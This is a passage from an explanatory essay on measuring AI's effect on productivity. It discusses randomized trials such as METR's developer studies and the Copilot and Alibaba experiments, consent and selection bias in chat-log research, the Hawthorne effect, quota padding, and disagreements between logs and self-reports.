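Suppose 80 percent of the assigned group and 20 percent of the control group use AI, and the assigned group produces 6 percent more. The assignment changed the behavior of 60 percent of people, so the effect on them is 6 ÷ (0.80 − 0.20) = 10 percent. This assumes that the offer affects output only through AI use and doesn't put anyone off using AI. The 10 percent applies to people whom the offer persuaded, and could be quite wrong for those who would have used AI anyway or who refuse it. Calculating the effect this way is still usually better than excluding people who don't follow their assignment, as the "Dear Diary" trial did.

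The effect of having access to AI can be much smaller than the effect of using it. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a four-week trial from early 2024 in which the Chinese retailer Alibaba randomly gave 2,895 of 5,940 new customer-service agents an AI assistant that suggested what a customer's problem was and how to solve it. Access cut the time agents took to identify the problem by 7.9 percent. But agents used the suggestions in only about 29 percent of chats on an average day. Adjusting for this gives an estimated reduction of 27.6 percent if they used them in every chat. The adjustment extrapolates well beyond typical use, and agents may have used the suggestions mainly where they helped most. Ni and colleagues found no significant effects among agents who had access but never used the assistant, which supports the adjustment.

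Even the larger percentage applies only to identifying the problem, which took about 36 seconds of a chat that lasted almost eight minutes. Access to the assistant shortened the whole chat by 1.1 percent. Customers gave slightly higher ratings, but they were just as likely to come back with the same problem within three days. Among agents who had been in the top fifth for ratings, ratings fell and repeat contacts rose, which timing only the first step would not have shown. Ni and colleagues suggest that the assistant disrupted how these agents managed several chats at once.

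### Company trials of early assistants

The first large trials in software also came from companies deciding whether to buy or roll out a tool. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined trials of GitHub Copilot at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer. The trials began in 2022 and 2023, when Copilot mainly suggested code as a developer typed. Across 4,867 developers, using Copilot raised completed pull requests by 26 percent. The standard error was 10.3 points, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 6 to 46 percent.

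| Company | Effect of use on pull requests | Standard error (points) | Weight in combined figure | Estimate ignoring random assignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 27.4% | 12.9 | 64% | 7.6% |
| Accenture | 17.9% | 18.7 | 30% | 52.7% |
| Unnamed manufacturer | 54.0% | 42.6 | 6% | 1.7% |
| Combined | 26.1% | 10.3 | 100% | 6.2% |

The weights are based on the standard errors, so more precise trials count for more. The last column compares changes in output between developers who had started using Copilot and those who hadn't, regardless of which group they were in. This comparison gives a much larger effect than the experiment at Accenture and a much smaller one at the other two companies. Self-selection may therefore bias results in either direction, but the experimental estimates are so noisy that chance could explain much of the difference.

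The intervals are this wide, despite the thousands of developers, partly because most developers completed no pull requests in a typical week. Low take-up widened them further. At Microsoft, only 8.5 percent of the assigned group signed up in the first two weeks. Reminder emails five months later raised this to 42.5 percent, but by May 2023 the control group was asking for Copilot too, and Microsoft ended the experiment. A second trial at Accenture ended when layoffs affected 42 percent of participants. It estimated a 39 percent fall in pull requests, with a standard error of 37 points, and including it would lower the combined gain to 21 percent.

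Microsoft's later trial of M365 Copilot covered a much wider range of work. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) followed 7,137 workers at 66 large firms. Half of them received access for six months between September 2023 and October 2024. Telemetry from Microsoft's software showed that access reduced time spent on email by 1.3 hours a week, from an average of 11.7. Adjusted for use, the reduction was 3.6 hours a week for people who used Copilot in at least half of the weeks.

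The 3.6-hour estimate may be too high, because the correction attributes the whole difference between the groups to regular users, and someone who used Copilot in a third of the weeks could also have saved time. The trial also measures what Copilot added to whatever AI people already had, rather than comparing Copilot with working without AI, since some people in the control group obtained Copilot licenses and both groups could use ChatGPT.

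Time spent in meetings didn't change on average. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), an earlier analysis of 56 of the firms, found that meeting time fell significantly at as many firms as it rose. Dillon and colleagues suggest that people can change how they handle email on their own but need their coworkers' agreement to change meetings. The trial was poorly suited to testing this, because the typical participant had only one close coworker with Copilot.

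The telemetry also couldn't show what people did with the time. Regular users gained about four hours a week of "concentration time", defined as any block of at least 30 minutes in the working day without email activity. Spending less time on email therefore tends to raise the measure, whether or not anyone is concentrating.

### METR's early-2025 trial

METR's first trial, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), measured time on fixed tasks, so developers couldn't appear more productive by splitting their work into more pull requests. METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years, and paid them $150 an hour. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards. Developers listed real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and forecast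 how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly decided whether they could use AI for each task.

The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none, and mostly chose Cursor, an AI code editor, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI allowed (95 percent confidence interval, 2 to 39 percent). The developers had forecast that AI would reduce their time by 24 percent, and after the study they estimated that it had reduced it by 20 percent. Among outside experts, economists predicted a 39 percent reduction and machine learning researchers predicted 38 percent.

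The developers could tell how long their tasks took, but not how long the same tasks would have taken without AI. On tasks with screen recordings, the times they reported implied a slowdown of 24 percent, compared with 25 percent from the recordings. They also forecast fairly well which tasks would take longest, with correlations of about 0.6.

This perception gap is better established than the slowdown. Developers believed AI had saved them 20 percent of their time, so they would have been off by 22 points even if it had added only 2 percent, the bottom of the interval. METR (2025) considered emphasizing the gap in its announcement for this reason, and because it suspected the slowdown might not hold for other ways of working or future models.

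In the recordings that METR labeled, developers used no AI in 16 percent of the tasks where it was allowed, and used it in 3 of the 54 where it wasn't. If those rates held for all tasks, correcting for them would raise the estimated slowdown from 19 to about 24 percent. A few developers left assigned tasks unfinished, but those who finished all of theirs were slowed by 21 percent.

The developers could choose whether to use AI, and Becker and colleagues think overoptimism led them to use it when it didn't help. The developers accepted fewer than 44 percent of Cursor's suggestions, and on tasks where AI was allowed, they spent about 9 percent of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. Some may have traded speed for less effort, and 69 percent kept using Cursor after the study. AI slowed them more on tasks they already knew well, where it had less to offer, so the finding doesn't extend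 to beginners or to small new projects. The models are also long out of date.

Outside reanalyses have tested how much the 19 percent slowdown depends on the method. Lijo shows that the same data can give 24 or 34 percent. The difference between 19 and 24 comes from the averaging method. Suppose AI lengthens a 10-minute task to 20 minutes and shortens a 100-minute task to 80. Averaging the proportional changes, as METR's main method does, gives a slowdown of 26 percent, although total time falls by 9 percent. In METR's data, both approaches show a slowdown. The 34 percent figure leaves out METR's adjustment for the AI group being randomly assigned slightly harder tasks. Because nobody did the same task both with and without AI, Lijo calculates that AI could have sped up anywhere from 3 to 82 percent of the tasks.

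*Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong, uses the trial to estimate what similar trials with other developers and projects would find. It assumes that results vary between trials about as much as they do in medicine and economics. On that assumption, the probability that AI of that period slowed developers on average across such settings is between 71 and 79 percent. In one version, the average effect could range from 55 percent less time to 193 percent more. The range is this wide mostly because of the assumed variation, which a single trial can't measure. The reanalysis barely changes the interval for METR's own 16 developers.

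### The late-2025 follow-up

In August 2025, METR began a larger trial with newer tools, including coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex. As METR (2026) reports, it collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers, 10 of them from the first trial. A negative figure means that tasks took less time with AI:

| Developers | Change in time with AI | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial (16) | +19% | +2% to +39% |
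| Follow-up, returning (10) | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Follow-up, new (47) | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both follow-up intervals include zero, and METR considers the data only very weak evidence about the size of any gain. Its main concern is that some developers and tasks were missing from the study. More developers than before declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

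If developers withhold even a few of the tasks that AI speeds up most, a trial can miss most of the gain. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI. AI cuts the time by 10 percent on eight of them and by 90 percent on the other two. If she submits only the first eight, the trial will measure a time saving of 10 percent, but the saving across all ten is 26 percent.

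Some developers were also less likely to finish tasks on which they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of them. If the unfinished tasks were the slowest, the remaining ones would make working without AI look faster than it is. METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound on the true gain. Even if the bias runs in that direction, METR's 18 percent estimate for the returning developers could still be too high by chance. METR also notes that the missing developers and tasks seem to be a minority, which limits the bias.

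The argument assumes that developers know where AI helps, which the first trial gives some reason to doubt. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a reanalysis by a pseudonymous blogger, partially tests this assumption. Across all developers, AI saved about 6 percent of the time. It saved 12 percent on tasks where developers had forecast a saving of at least an hour and 5 percent on the rest, so the forecasts seem to be somewhat informative. But TFD leaned toward a cutoff that made the difference larger. TFD also estimated a saving of about 20 percent by assuming that half of the developers and tasks were missing and that these resembled the most favorable cases in the data. The true figure could be higher still if the missing cases were unlike any in the sample.

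Agents also made time harder to measure. Some developers worked on an unrelated task while an agent ran, and found it difficult to say how long the agent's task took. Counting the whole wait makes AI look slower than it was, while counting only the minutes spent typing instructions may leave out time the developer spent thinking about the agent's work.

The two trials differ in other ways that make it hard to infer a trend. METR cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour for the second trial, which probably discouraged some people from taking part or from submitting tasks they would hate to do without AI. The new developers also worked on a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones. The first trial had some selection too. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant describes holding back tasks that felt too important or daunting to do without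 AI, so the 19 percent figure may somewhat overstate how much AI slowed developers down. Based on conversations with participants, METR thinks AI sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier.

Fifty-seven developers took part when METR tried to repeat its study, but they could not represent the heaviest users of AI, and the study lost the tasks on which those users expected AI to help most. The Next Web's *Developers won't work without AI anymore* overstated the problem when it reported that METR could not repeat the study because developers refused to take part.

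### Trials that people will still join

METR is considering several ways to avoid this problem. In a shorter trial with higher pay, people would give up AI for days instead of months, but researchers would learn less about lasting changes in how they work. Assigning each developer to use AI for all tasks or none would remove the incentive to hold back particular tasks. But developers who dislike losing AI on half their tasks are even less likely to join a trial where they might lose it on all of them, and the trial would need more people for the same precision.

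Researchers can also assign tasks instead of studying participants' own work. In *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?* (2026), some participants could use Figma Make, which turns written prompts into designs, for a set of design tasks. Access reduced total time by 27 percent, or about 15 minutes. One long task had a large influence on that total, and the saving was 20 percent when each task counted equally.

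In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) had 1,174 adults aged 25 to 45 complete an online business exercise with or without an AI assistant. AI improved everyone's performance, and people with less education gained the most. Because the researchers recruited participants outside firms, they could compare people with very different levels of education, who would seldom do the same job. But the experiment does not show how much of an ordinary week people spend on such tasks, or whether they would use AI for them outside a study.

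A company can delay some workers' access to AI instead of denying it. The manufacturer in Cui and colleagues' study invited all of its developers to use Copilot, in random order, within about six weeks. Few people would object to such a short wait, but it left little time to compare developers who had access with those who didn't, which helps explain the standard error of 43 points.

Another option is to let everyone use AI and randomly encourage some people to use it more. Microsoft's first Copilot trial became such an experiment after the control group gained access, because only the original treatment group had received emails promoting the tool. By January 2024, 75.6 percent of the treatment group had adopted Copilot, compared with 64 percent of the control group. With that 11.6-point gap, a 10 percent effect on users would appear as a difference of only 1.2 percent between the groups.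 Detecting it would take about 27 times as many people as a trial with a 60-point gap, because the required sample is inversely proportional to the square of the gap. As AI use becomes nearly universal, the gap will shrink further unless the encouragement is very strong.

Researchers may find it easier to recruit people for a trial that compares two AI tools, or one tool with and without a particular feature. Nobody has to work without AI, so the most dependent users can take part. Such a trial can show whether a new agent is worth buying, but not how much AI has changed people's work since they started using it.

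## Consent, selection bias and the effect of being observed

When researchers ask permission, people can refuse, and those who agree may differ from those who don't, as the developers and tasks missing from METR's second trial show. Asking also tells people they are being studied, which may change what they do. An AI company that analyzes logs it already holds largely avoids both problems, because it doesn't ask users to take part and most of them aren't thinking about researchers as they type. But consent is weaker, since those users never agreed to the particular study.

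### Four ways of getting permission

| Arrangement | What people agree to | Who is left out | Do they know they are being studied? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terms of service | General terms, when they open an account | People who use other products | Only if they read the terms |
| Opt-in research | One study or interview | People who decline or ignore the invitation | Yes |
| Data donation | Handing over past conversations | People who decline or never hear of the study | Yes, but usually not when they wrote the messages |
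| Employer telemetry | Often nothing beyond the job itself | People using private accounts | Usually, if the employer is open about it |

Anthropic tells users in its privacy documentation that it may publish aggregate findings about how people use its models, and that employees can't read raw conversations when they use Clio for this. It doesn't ask them about individual studies. For part of the 2026 pilot with outside researchers, Anthropic sampled Claude Code sessions only from consumers who had separately agreed to let it use their data to improve its models, which isn't the same as agreeing to a productivity study. The pilot also excluded Team, Enterprise and API customers, and therefore most of the AI use that employers pay for.

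Terms of service can't guarantee where logs will end up. In May 2025, in a copyright case whose plaintiffs include The New York Times, a US magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. That November, the judge ordered the company to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds, but users had little say.

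Researchers who run opt-in studies ask for consent explicitly, though they can ask for a lot. People who take part in Anthropic Interviewer, Anthropic's interview program, agree that the company may combine their answers with aggregated summaries of their Claude use. Depending on the choices they make during the session, the company may also share their answers with outside researchers or journalists.

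In data donation, researchers ask people to export their own logs and share them. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), which shares its title with OpenAI's study, collected complete ChatGPT histories from paid participants in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Software in each participant's browser removed names and contact details before the upload, but it couldn't reliably remove descriptions of workplaces or other people. An analyst who donates her history may therefore share her employer's accounts and her complaints about a colleague without the employer's or the colleague's consent.

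Better anonymity can also make consent harder to withdraw. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) warned participants that they couldn't have their histories deleted later, because the researchers would keep no link between a person and their data.

### Consent given to an employer

Employers can now get detailed reports on AI use from their AI vendors. Anthropic's *Smart reports, surveys, and pooled group budgets for Claude Enterprise* (2026) advertises reports on what work is happening and where, and surveys that collect feedback on it.

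European law makes it difficult for employers to justify such monitoring on the basis of employees' consent. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires consent to be freely given, specific, informed, and as easy to withdraw as to give. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, explains that an imbalance of power makes free consent hard to prove at work, because employees need to be confident that refusing won't hurt them. In 2017 a body representing the EU's privacy regulators concluded that employees can freely consent only in exceptional circumstances, as the National Law Review reported. Greece's regulator later fined the accounting firm PwC €150,000 for wrongly relying on its staff's consent, according to the law firm Blake Morgan.

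Employers can still monitor workers on other legal grounds, such as when processing the data is necessary to carry out the employment contract, but they must consider whether the monitoring is necessary, proportionate and transparent. In practice, whether workplace telemetry is legal in Europe depends mostly on the employer's reasons for it.

When researchers recruit through an employer and a manager hands out the consent form, almost everyone may sign it, which reduces selection bias, but they may sign because they are afraid to refuse. Researchers can reduce the pressure by asking employees directly and never telling the employer who agreed.

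### Whether aggregation makes consent unnecessary

One argument for skipping consent is that published totals expose nobody. Tamkin and colleagues argue that Clio's privacy protections and its value to the public justify using it. Anthropic now checks the data it releases to researchers against three criteria from draft European guidelines: nobody should be able to single out a person's record, link it to information held elsewhere, or infer anything specific about an individual. It gave a team at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users in the pilot's data. The team identified nobody, but it linked one group of conversations to a popular open-source project.

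A second argument is that asking for consent can ruin the research. According to *Opt-In and Opt-Out Consent Procedures* (de Man, Wieland-Jorna and colleagues, 2023), the Dutch code of conduct for health research lets researchers use patient records without consent if asking would produce a low or selective response that they couldn't correct for. The research must also be in the public interest, the patients must not have objected, and the researchers must protect the data.

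The main counterargument is that consent also gives people a say in what their information is used for. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* draws on Helen Nissenbaum's idea of contextual integrity, the principle that information should flow in ways that fit the setting in which people shared it. An analyst who tells a chatbot that she struggles with spreadsheets might object to being counted in a statistic that helps her employer decide which jobs to automate, even if nobody could identify her from it. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge the related risk that totals can reveal something sensitive about a community without identifying any of its members.

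The protections also depend on company policy. When Anthropic uses Clio to look for misuse, it drops the minimum group sizes and can trace results to individual accounts, though only a few authorized staff can see those results. Annamalai and colleagues argue that layers of filtering aren't enough to protect privacy without a mathematical guarantee, but Anthropic considers the kind of attack they describe impractical.

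Aggregation does more to address users' worries about having their data exposed than their worries about what it is used for. Announcing each study and letting users opt out would give them some say over that use, and probably few would leave. But users would then know they were being studied, which could change how they behave.

### Checking a company's logs from outside

Weak consent would be easier to accept if outsiders could verify what companies report. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) argues that it is nearly impossible for outsiders to verify companies' safety claims, because only the companies have access to the interaction logs and incident reports.

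Anthropic's pilot allowed some outside scrutiny. The three research teams were free to publish findings that Anthropic disliked, and anyone can download the results they worked from. But Anthropic picked teams it already had relationships with, drew the samples, ran the analysis and reviewed every group of conversations before sharing it. It redacted or removed between 1.8 and 3.3 percent of these groups in each study, mostly because they described ways around its safeguards. It also dropped all the results for one of Oxford's questions because it suspected that the wording had produced misleading categories. Outsiders can check the researchers' reasoning from the totals, but not whether the sample was random or the labels were right.

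Other arrangements would allow deeper checks. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes software from the nonprofit OpenMined that lets researchers analyze a company's user logs while the logs stay private. A company could still cheat by deleting records first, and the paper suggests adding a way to detect this in future versions. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes letting independent evaluators see operational logs and complaint records and interview staff at the organizations using the AI.

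As another check, a few hundred users could donate their exported conversations and allow the company to release its labels for them. Researchers could then read the conversations and count the labeling errors. Donors' conversations may be unusual, but this would still test the labels on real traffic, which nobody outside the company can do now.

### How refusal distorts a sample

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived the identity behind the earlier comparison of vaccine surveys. It gives the gap between the average in the data and the average in the population:

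error = ρ × √((1 − f) ÷ f) × σ

Here f is the share of the population in the data, σ is the standard deviation of people's answers, and ρ is the correlation between being in the data and giving a high answer. In a random sample, ρ is zero on average. It is positive if people with high answers are more likely to respond.

Suppose a survey asks workers whether AI makes them faster, and half of all workers would say yes, so σ is 0.5. If 2 percent of workers respond, as in METR's survey, the middle term is √(0.98 ÷ 0.02) = 7. With a correlation of only 0.05, the error is 0.05 × 7 × 0.5 = 0.175, so 67.5 percent of respondents say yes instead of 50. This would happen if 2.7 percent of the workers who would say yes responded but only 1.3 percent of the others did, and people who like AI could easily be twice as likely to answer a survey about it.

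With these values, the survey would be about as accurate as a random sample of eight people, whether it had 2,000 respondents or 2 million. Meng estimated a much smaller correlation, about −0.005, for people who said they would vote for Donald Trump in 2016. With that correlation, answers from 2.3 million people, about 1 percent of eligible voters, are still no more accurate than a random sample of 400.

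The formula also shows why how consent is requested matters. In the one study in de Man and colleagues' review that tried both methods, 21 percent of people agreed when they had to opt in, and 95.6 percent stayed in when they had to opt out. With a correlation of 0.05 and an evenly split yes/no question, the error would be about 5 points under opt-in and half a point under opt-out. The average consent rate across the opt-in studies was much higher, at 84 percent. But those who consented tended to have more education and higher incomes, and both could easily be related to how people use AI.

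For a company's logs, f depends on whom the claim is about. If the claim is about all of the company's own users, and the logs are complete, f is 1 and there is no selection error. If the claim is about a country's 150 million workers, of whom 15 million use the product, f is 0.1. The same correlation of 0.05 then gives an error of 7.5 points, about what one would expect from a random sample of 44 workers. That bias remains whether the company analyzes all 15 million users or a random million of them.

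Researchers can seldom use the identity to correct an estimate, because calculating ρ requires knowing the true average. Official vaccination counts provided the true average for the vaccine surveys, but no comparable count exists for AI use at work. *Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to the vaccine study, objects that the framework doesn't account for errors other than sampling bias. Applied to conversation logs, for instance, it would attribute labeling errors to sampling bias. The reply also argues that ρ doesn't help judge whether a survey is suitable for tracking trends. The identity is most useful for estimating how large the error could be under plausible correlations.

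### Who donates their conversations

Data donation lets people consent to sharing messages they wrote before they knew of the study, which largely avoids the effect of being observed. However, it is prone to selection bias. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026), which uses the same panel as the four-country study, describes its participants as a convenience sample of people on Clickworker, a crowdsourcing site, who were willing to share their history for pay. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) had participants use their GDPR right to request their data, but accepted only people with at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity. These requirements suit a study of how use changes over time, but they exclude people who tried ChatGPT and gave up.

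Donors can differ from other users in unexpected ways. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), a study of Character.AI users, 237 participants donated their chat logs. Those who had used chatbots for longer, or who disclosed more about themselves, were more likely to donate, but more intensive users were less likely to.

The researchers could see these differences because everyone had filled in a survey first. They adjusted for the differences with a Heckman selection model, which estimates each person's chance of donating and uses it to correct the results. The correction depends on assumptions about how unmeasured reasons for donating relate to the outcome, which the data can't fully test. Weighting donors to match the population's age and education is simpler, but it works only if donors resemble non-donors of the same age and education.

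### Counting conversations or counting people

Heavy users skew a count of conversations even when the log includes everyone, and the size of the gap has a formula much like Meng's:

average per conversation − average per person = r × (s ÷ m) × σ

The mean and standard deviation of the number of conversations per person are m and s, σ is the standard deviation of the trait across people, and r is the correlation between the trait and the number of conversations. If half of users always delegate whole tasks and the other half never do, σ is 0.5. If s is also twice m and r is 0.2, the gap is 0.2 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.2, so delegation accounts for 70 percent of conversations although only 50 percent of users delegate.

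Weighting by tokens or spending can widen the gap. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft cracks down on employee AI use after one worker spent $28,000* (2026), the worker spent $28,000 in 28 days, while the median was about $300 a month. In a statistic weighted by spending, that worker would count as much as about 93 people at the median.

A claim that "most workers delegate" requires counting people, which privacy protections can make difficult. Each study in Anthropic's pilot drew its own random sample of conversations, and Anthropic doesn't currently support research that follows users over time. These limits make users harder to identify, but they also prevent outside researchers from telling whether existing users are delegating more or new users are arriving who already delegate. Donated histories can show whether the people who donate them came to delegate more over time or did so from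 the start.

### What happened at Hawthorne

The Hawthorne effect is a change in behavior caused by knowing that one is being studied. It is named after a telephone equipment factory near Chicago, where engineers tested from 1924 to 1927 whether better lighting made workers more productive. In the popular account, output rose with every change in the lighting, even when the engineers dimmed it, because the workers were responding to the attention.

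Experts thought for decades that the data from the Hawthorne lighting experiments were lost. Levitt and List (2009), in *Was There Really a Hawthorne Effect at the Hawthorne Plant?*, found them in archives in Milwaukee and Boston, and concluded that the famous pattern, in which output rose whenever the lighting changed, was "entirely fictional." The engineers changed the lights on Sundays, when the factory was closed, so every change took effect on a Monday. Output rose on those Mondays, but it rose just as much on Mondays without a change, because workers produced very little on Saturdays, the previous working day.

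The season better explains some of the data that looked more like a Hawthorne effect. In the first year, output climbed about 10 percent above its starting level, then declined when the experiments paused for the summer. But it also fell the next summer, including in two departments that had already left the experiment. Overall, output was 3 to 4 percent higher during experiments than before they began, but this difference disappeared when Levitt and List compared days in the same department and month. Workers did respond slightly more to changes in artificial light, which the engineers controlled, than to changes in daylight, but the evidence was weak.

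Being observed may still affect people's behavior, even though the original Hawthorne study was poor. In *Systematic review of the Hawthorne effect*, McCambridge, Witton and Elbourne (2014) reviewed 19 studies designed to measure such an effect, 18 of them from health research. Twelve found a statistically significant effect, but the studies were so different that they rejected the idea of a single Hawthorne effect. For example, answering a questionnaire can make people think about something they had never considered, which is different from performing for an observer.

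*Defining and evaluating the Hawthorne effect in primary care* (Berkhout, Berbra and colleagues, 2022) combined 15 later studies and found an odds ratio of 1.41. If 50 percent of people would do something unobserved, that ratio means about 58 percent would do it when studied. But among the eight better studies, the ratio was 1.04, equivalent to a rise from 50 to 51 percent, and the difference was not statistically significant. Poor study designs may therefore account for much of the apparent effect.

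Berkhout and colleagues began their review because of a puzzling result in their own trial of flu vaccination posters. Vaccination rose by about 3 percent both in waiting rooms with posters and in those without, while it fell across the district. If taking part in the trial caused the rise, it affected both groups equally, and the comparison between them was still valid. The same would hold for an AI trial in which everyone works a little harder because researchers are timing them.

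### Expecting AI to help

Expectations are harder to control for, because they can affect the two groups differently. In a drug trial, researchers can give the control group a dummy pill, but a worker always knows whether she has a chatbot. If she expects it to help, she may try harder when she has it, or give up sooner when she doesn't. Graders can judge the finished work fairly if they don't know which workers had AI help, but this doesn't remove a difference in effort.

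In METR's early 2025 trial, AI slowed down developers who had expected it to help, which is some evidence that expectations don't always produce the expected result. If the developers tried harder on the tasks where they could use AI, the true slowdown was larger than METR measured. They still believed afterward that AI had helped, so expectations may distort what people report more than how fast they work. That would make expectations a greater problem for surveys and diaries than for timed tasks.

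Researchers can also signal what they hope to find. In the SAP diary study, they encouraged developers to use AI for an hour a day, and in the "Dear Diary" trial, Microsoft engineers rated a Microsoft product. Some of the improvement in the engineers' opinions of Copilot could be politeness. Researchers could measure such effects by giving everyone the same tool and telling a random half that earlier users had found it very effective. Any difference in speed or ratings between the halves would come from expectations.

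### Padding the numbers

Telemetry avoids the effect of being observed only if people don't mind who is watching. Employees whose manager tracks their AI use have a reason to change it. In *When Less Is More*, Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied a Chinese medical-device company that introduced an AI assistant in March 2025. Only 14.8 percent of employees tried it in the first month. The company then required about 5,000 employees to submit at least 200 queries a month. It warned those who missed the target and fined repeat offenders 200 yuan, about 2 percent of average monthly pay.

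Another 40 percent of employees tried the assistant within two months, which would have looked like a great success on a dashboard. But of those who used it in a given month, 12 percent submitted exactly 200 queries and 95 percent submitted no more than 220. Queries surged toward the end of the month, and 31 percent were personal, off-task or exact repeats of the employee's earlier ones. This share is only a rough measure of padding, because it includes personal questions that people wanted answered and misses pointless questions that sounded like work.

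After complaints that the target took too much time, the company cut it to 100 in July. Some branches told their staff at once, while 15 kept enforcing the old target through December, so the researchers could compare the two groups. The lower target reduced monthly queries by 29 per person, or 30 percent. Repeated and off-task queries made up about 90 percent of the decline, and the number of other queries did not change significantly.

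Monthly sales also rose by 7 percent among the sales staff, the only group with individual performance data. Gong and colleagues suggest that employees shifted from filling the quota to more valuable uses of the assistant. Time saved can hardly explain the whole gain, because if a padded query takes two minutes, 29 fewer a month would free about an hour, less than 1 percent of working time. The target may have disrupted work by more than the time the queries took, especially near the end of the month. But the branches weren't chosen at random, and those that switched early may have differed in other ways, although sales followed similar trends before the switch.

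Similar padding at technology companies is called "tokenmaxxing". *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon scrapped a leaderboard of employees' AI use, and that Meta, Uber and AT&T began to cap use as costs rose. In October 2026, Amazon told workers to stop inflating their use to look productive, according to *Amazon Warns Their Workers to Stop "Tokenmaxxing" Padding Their Ai Usage* (WOAI, 2026). A researcher who saw only these companies' totals might conclude that AI became much more useful and then less so, when it was the incentive to use it that changed. Counts for each employee can reveal a cluster just above a target, but aggregating them to protect privacy would hide it.

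## When logs and self-reports disagree

Suppose the consulting analyst says in a survey that she wrote most of a report herself, but a model labels her conversation as automated because she took the chatbot's first draft and left. She may be misreporting because she has forgotten how much of the draft she kept or wants to look hardworking. The log may omit part of the work, such as an hour she spent rewriting the draft in her word processor. Or the two records may measure different things, since the label describes the chat and her answer describes the finished report.

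When the log and the survey cover different people, differences between the two groups may also explain the gap. A linked survey rules this out by matching each person's answers to their own logs.

### Phones and social media

Screen-time researchers faced this problem well before chatbots. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies* (Parry, Davidson and colleagues, 2021) combined studies that both logged people's digital media use and asked them about it. Most of the studies concerned phones. Across 66 comparisons with about 52,000 participants, the average correlation between self-reports and logs was 0.38. People who reported more use tended to have more logged use, but self-reports accounted for only about 14 percent of the variation in the logs (0.38²).

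The average self-report came within 5 percent of the logged average in only 3 of 49 comparisons; it was too high in 23 and too low in 23. In one extreme case, people reported an average of 73 minutes when the logged average was 4. Overall, reports were 21 percent higher than logs, but the 95 percent interval ran from 6 percent lower to 54 percent higher. Researchers therefore can't correct a survey by subtracting a standard amount.

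The logs may have been partly to blame. A phone can record an app as in use while it runs in the background, and it doesn't record what its owner does on a laptop. If the errors in the two records are unrelated,

observed correlation = (correlation of self-report with true use) × (correlation of log with true use)

If the log were perfect, the correlation between self-reports and true use would be 0.38. If the log's own correlation with true use were 0.8, the correlation between self-reports and true use would be 0.38 ÷ 0.8, or about 0.48. That is still poor, and Parry and colleagues recommend using logs in almost all cases.

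Their advice suits screen time, because a phone records roughly what the question is about. It suits work with AI less well, because a question about productivity covers a whole job and the chat log records only part of it. Even for phones, the correlation between self-reports and logs fell to 0.25 when researchers asked about "problematic" use instead of amount of use. That low correlation doesn't mean people answered wrongly, since someone who uses a phone for only an hour a day can still feel unable to put it down.

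### Different people in each record

*Evolving with AI* compares two years of telemetry from 800 users of JetBrains code editors with a survey of 62 other developers. Half of the 800 used JetBrains' AI assistant every month from April to October 2024, and the other half never used it. The table shows how survey respondents thought AI had changed their work, and how much the closest measure in the logs rose or fell each month.

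| Survey question | Said it increased | Saw no change | Measure in the logs | Monthly trend, AI users | Monthly trend, non-users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity | 82% | 15% | Characters typed | +587 | +75 |
| Code quality | 48% | 42% | Debugging sessions | No clear trend | −0.5 |
| Editing own code | 44% | 50% | Deletions | +102 | +7.6 |
| Using outside code | 37% | 44% | Pastes from outside the editor | +1 | +0.4 |
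| Switching context | 26% | 53% | Returns to the editor window | +6.4 | −7.6 |

The paper may be right that AI reshapes developers' work in ways they often don't notice, but some of the changes are small. If returns to the editor grow by an extra 6.4 each month, after two years there are about 150 more a month, or roughly seven more per working day. A developer who hadn't noticed these, or didn't think they mattered, could reasonably answer "no change". AI users also typed much more, and their deletions rose by only about 17 for every 100 extra characters. Someone who deletes more because they write more may feel that their editing habits are the same.

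The two groups also used different tools. Of the 62 survey respondents, 23 used JetBrains' assistant and 42 used ChatGPT, often outside the editor. Just 67 of the 1,231 people JetBrains invited completed the survey, and five of those had never used AI for coding. The comparison can't separate misreporting from the other explanations, and the paper describes the survey and the logs as measures of different constructs.

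A similar problem affects a gap between self-reports and logs in Anthropic's research. Anthropic recruited 1,250 professionals through crowdwork sites and had Claude interview each of them for 10 to 15 minutes. *Introducing Anthropic Interviewer* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that 65 percent described AI's primary role in their work as augmentation and 35 percent as automation. In Claude.ai conversations from August 2025, the shares were 47 percent augmentation and 49 percent automation.

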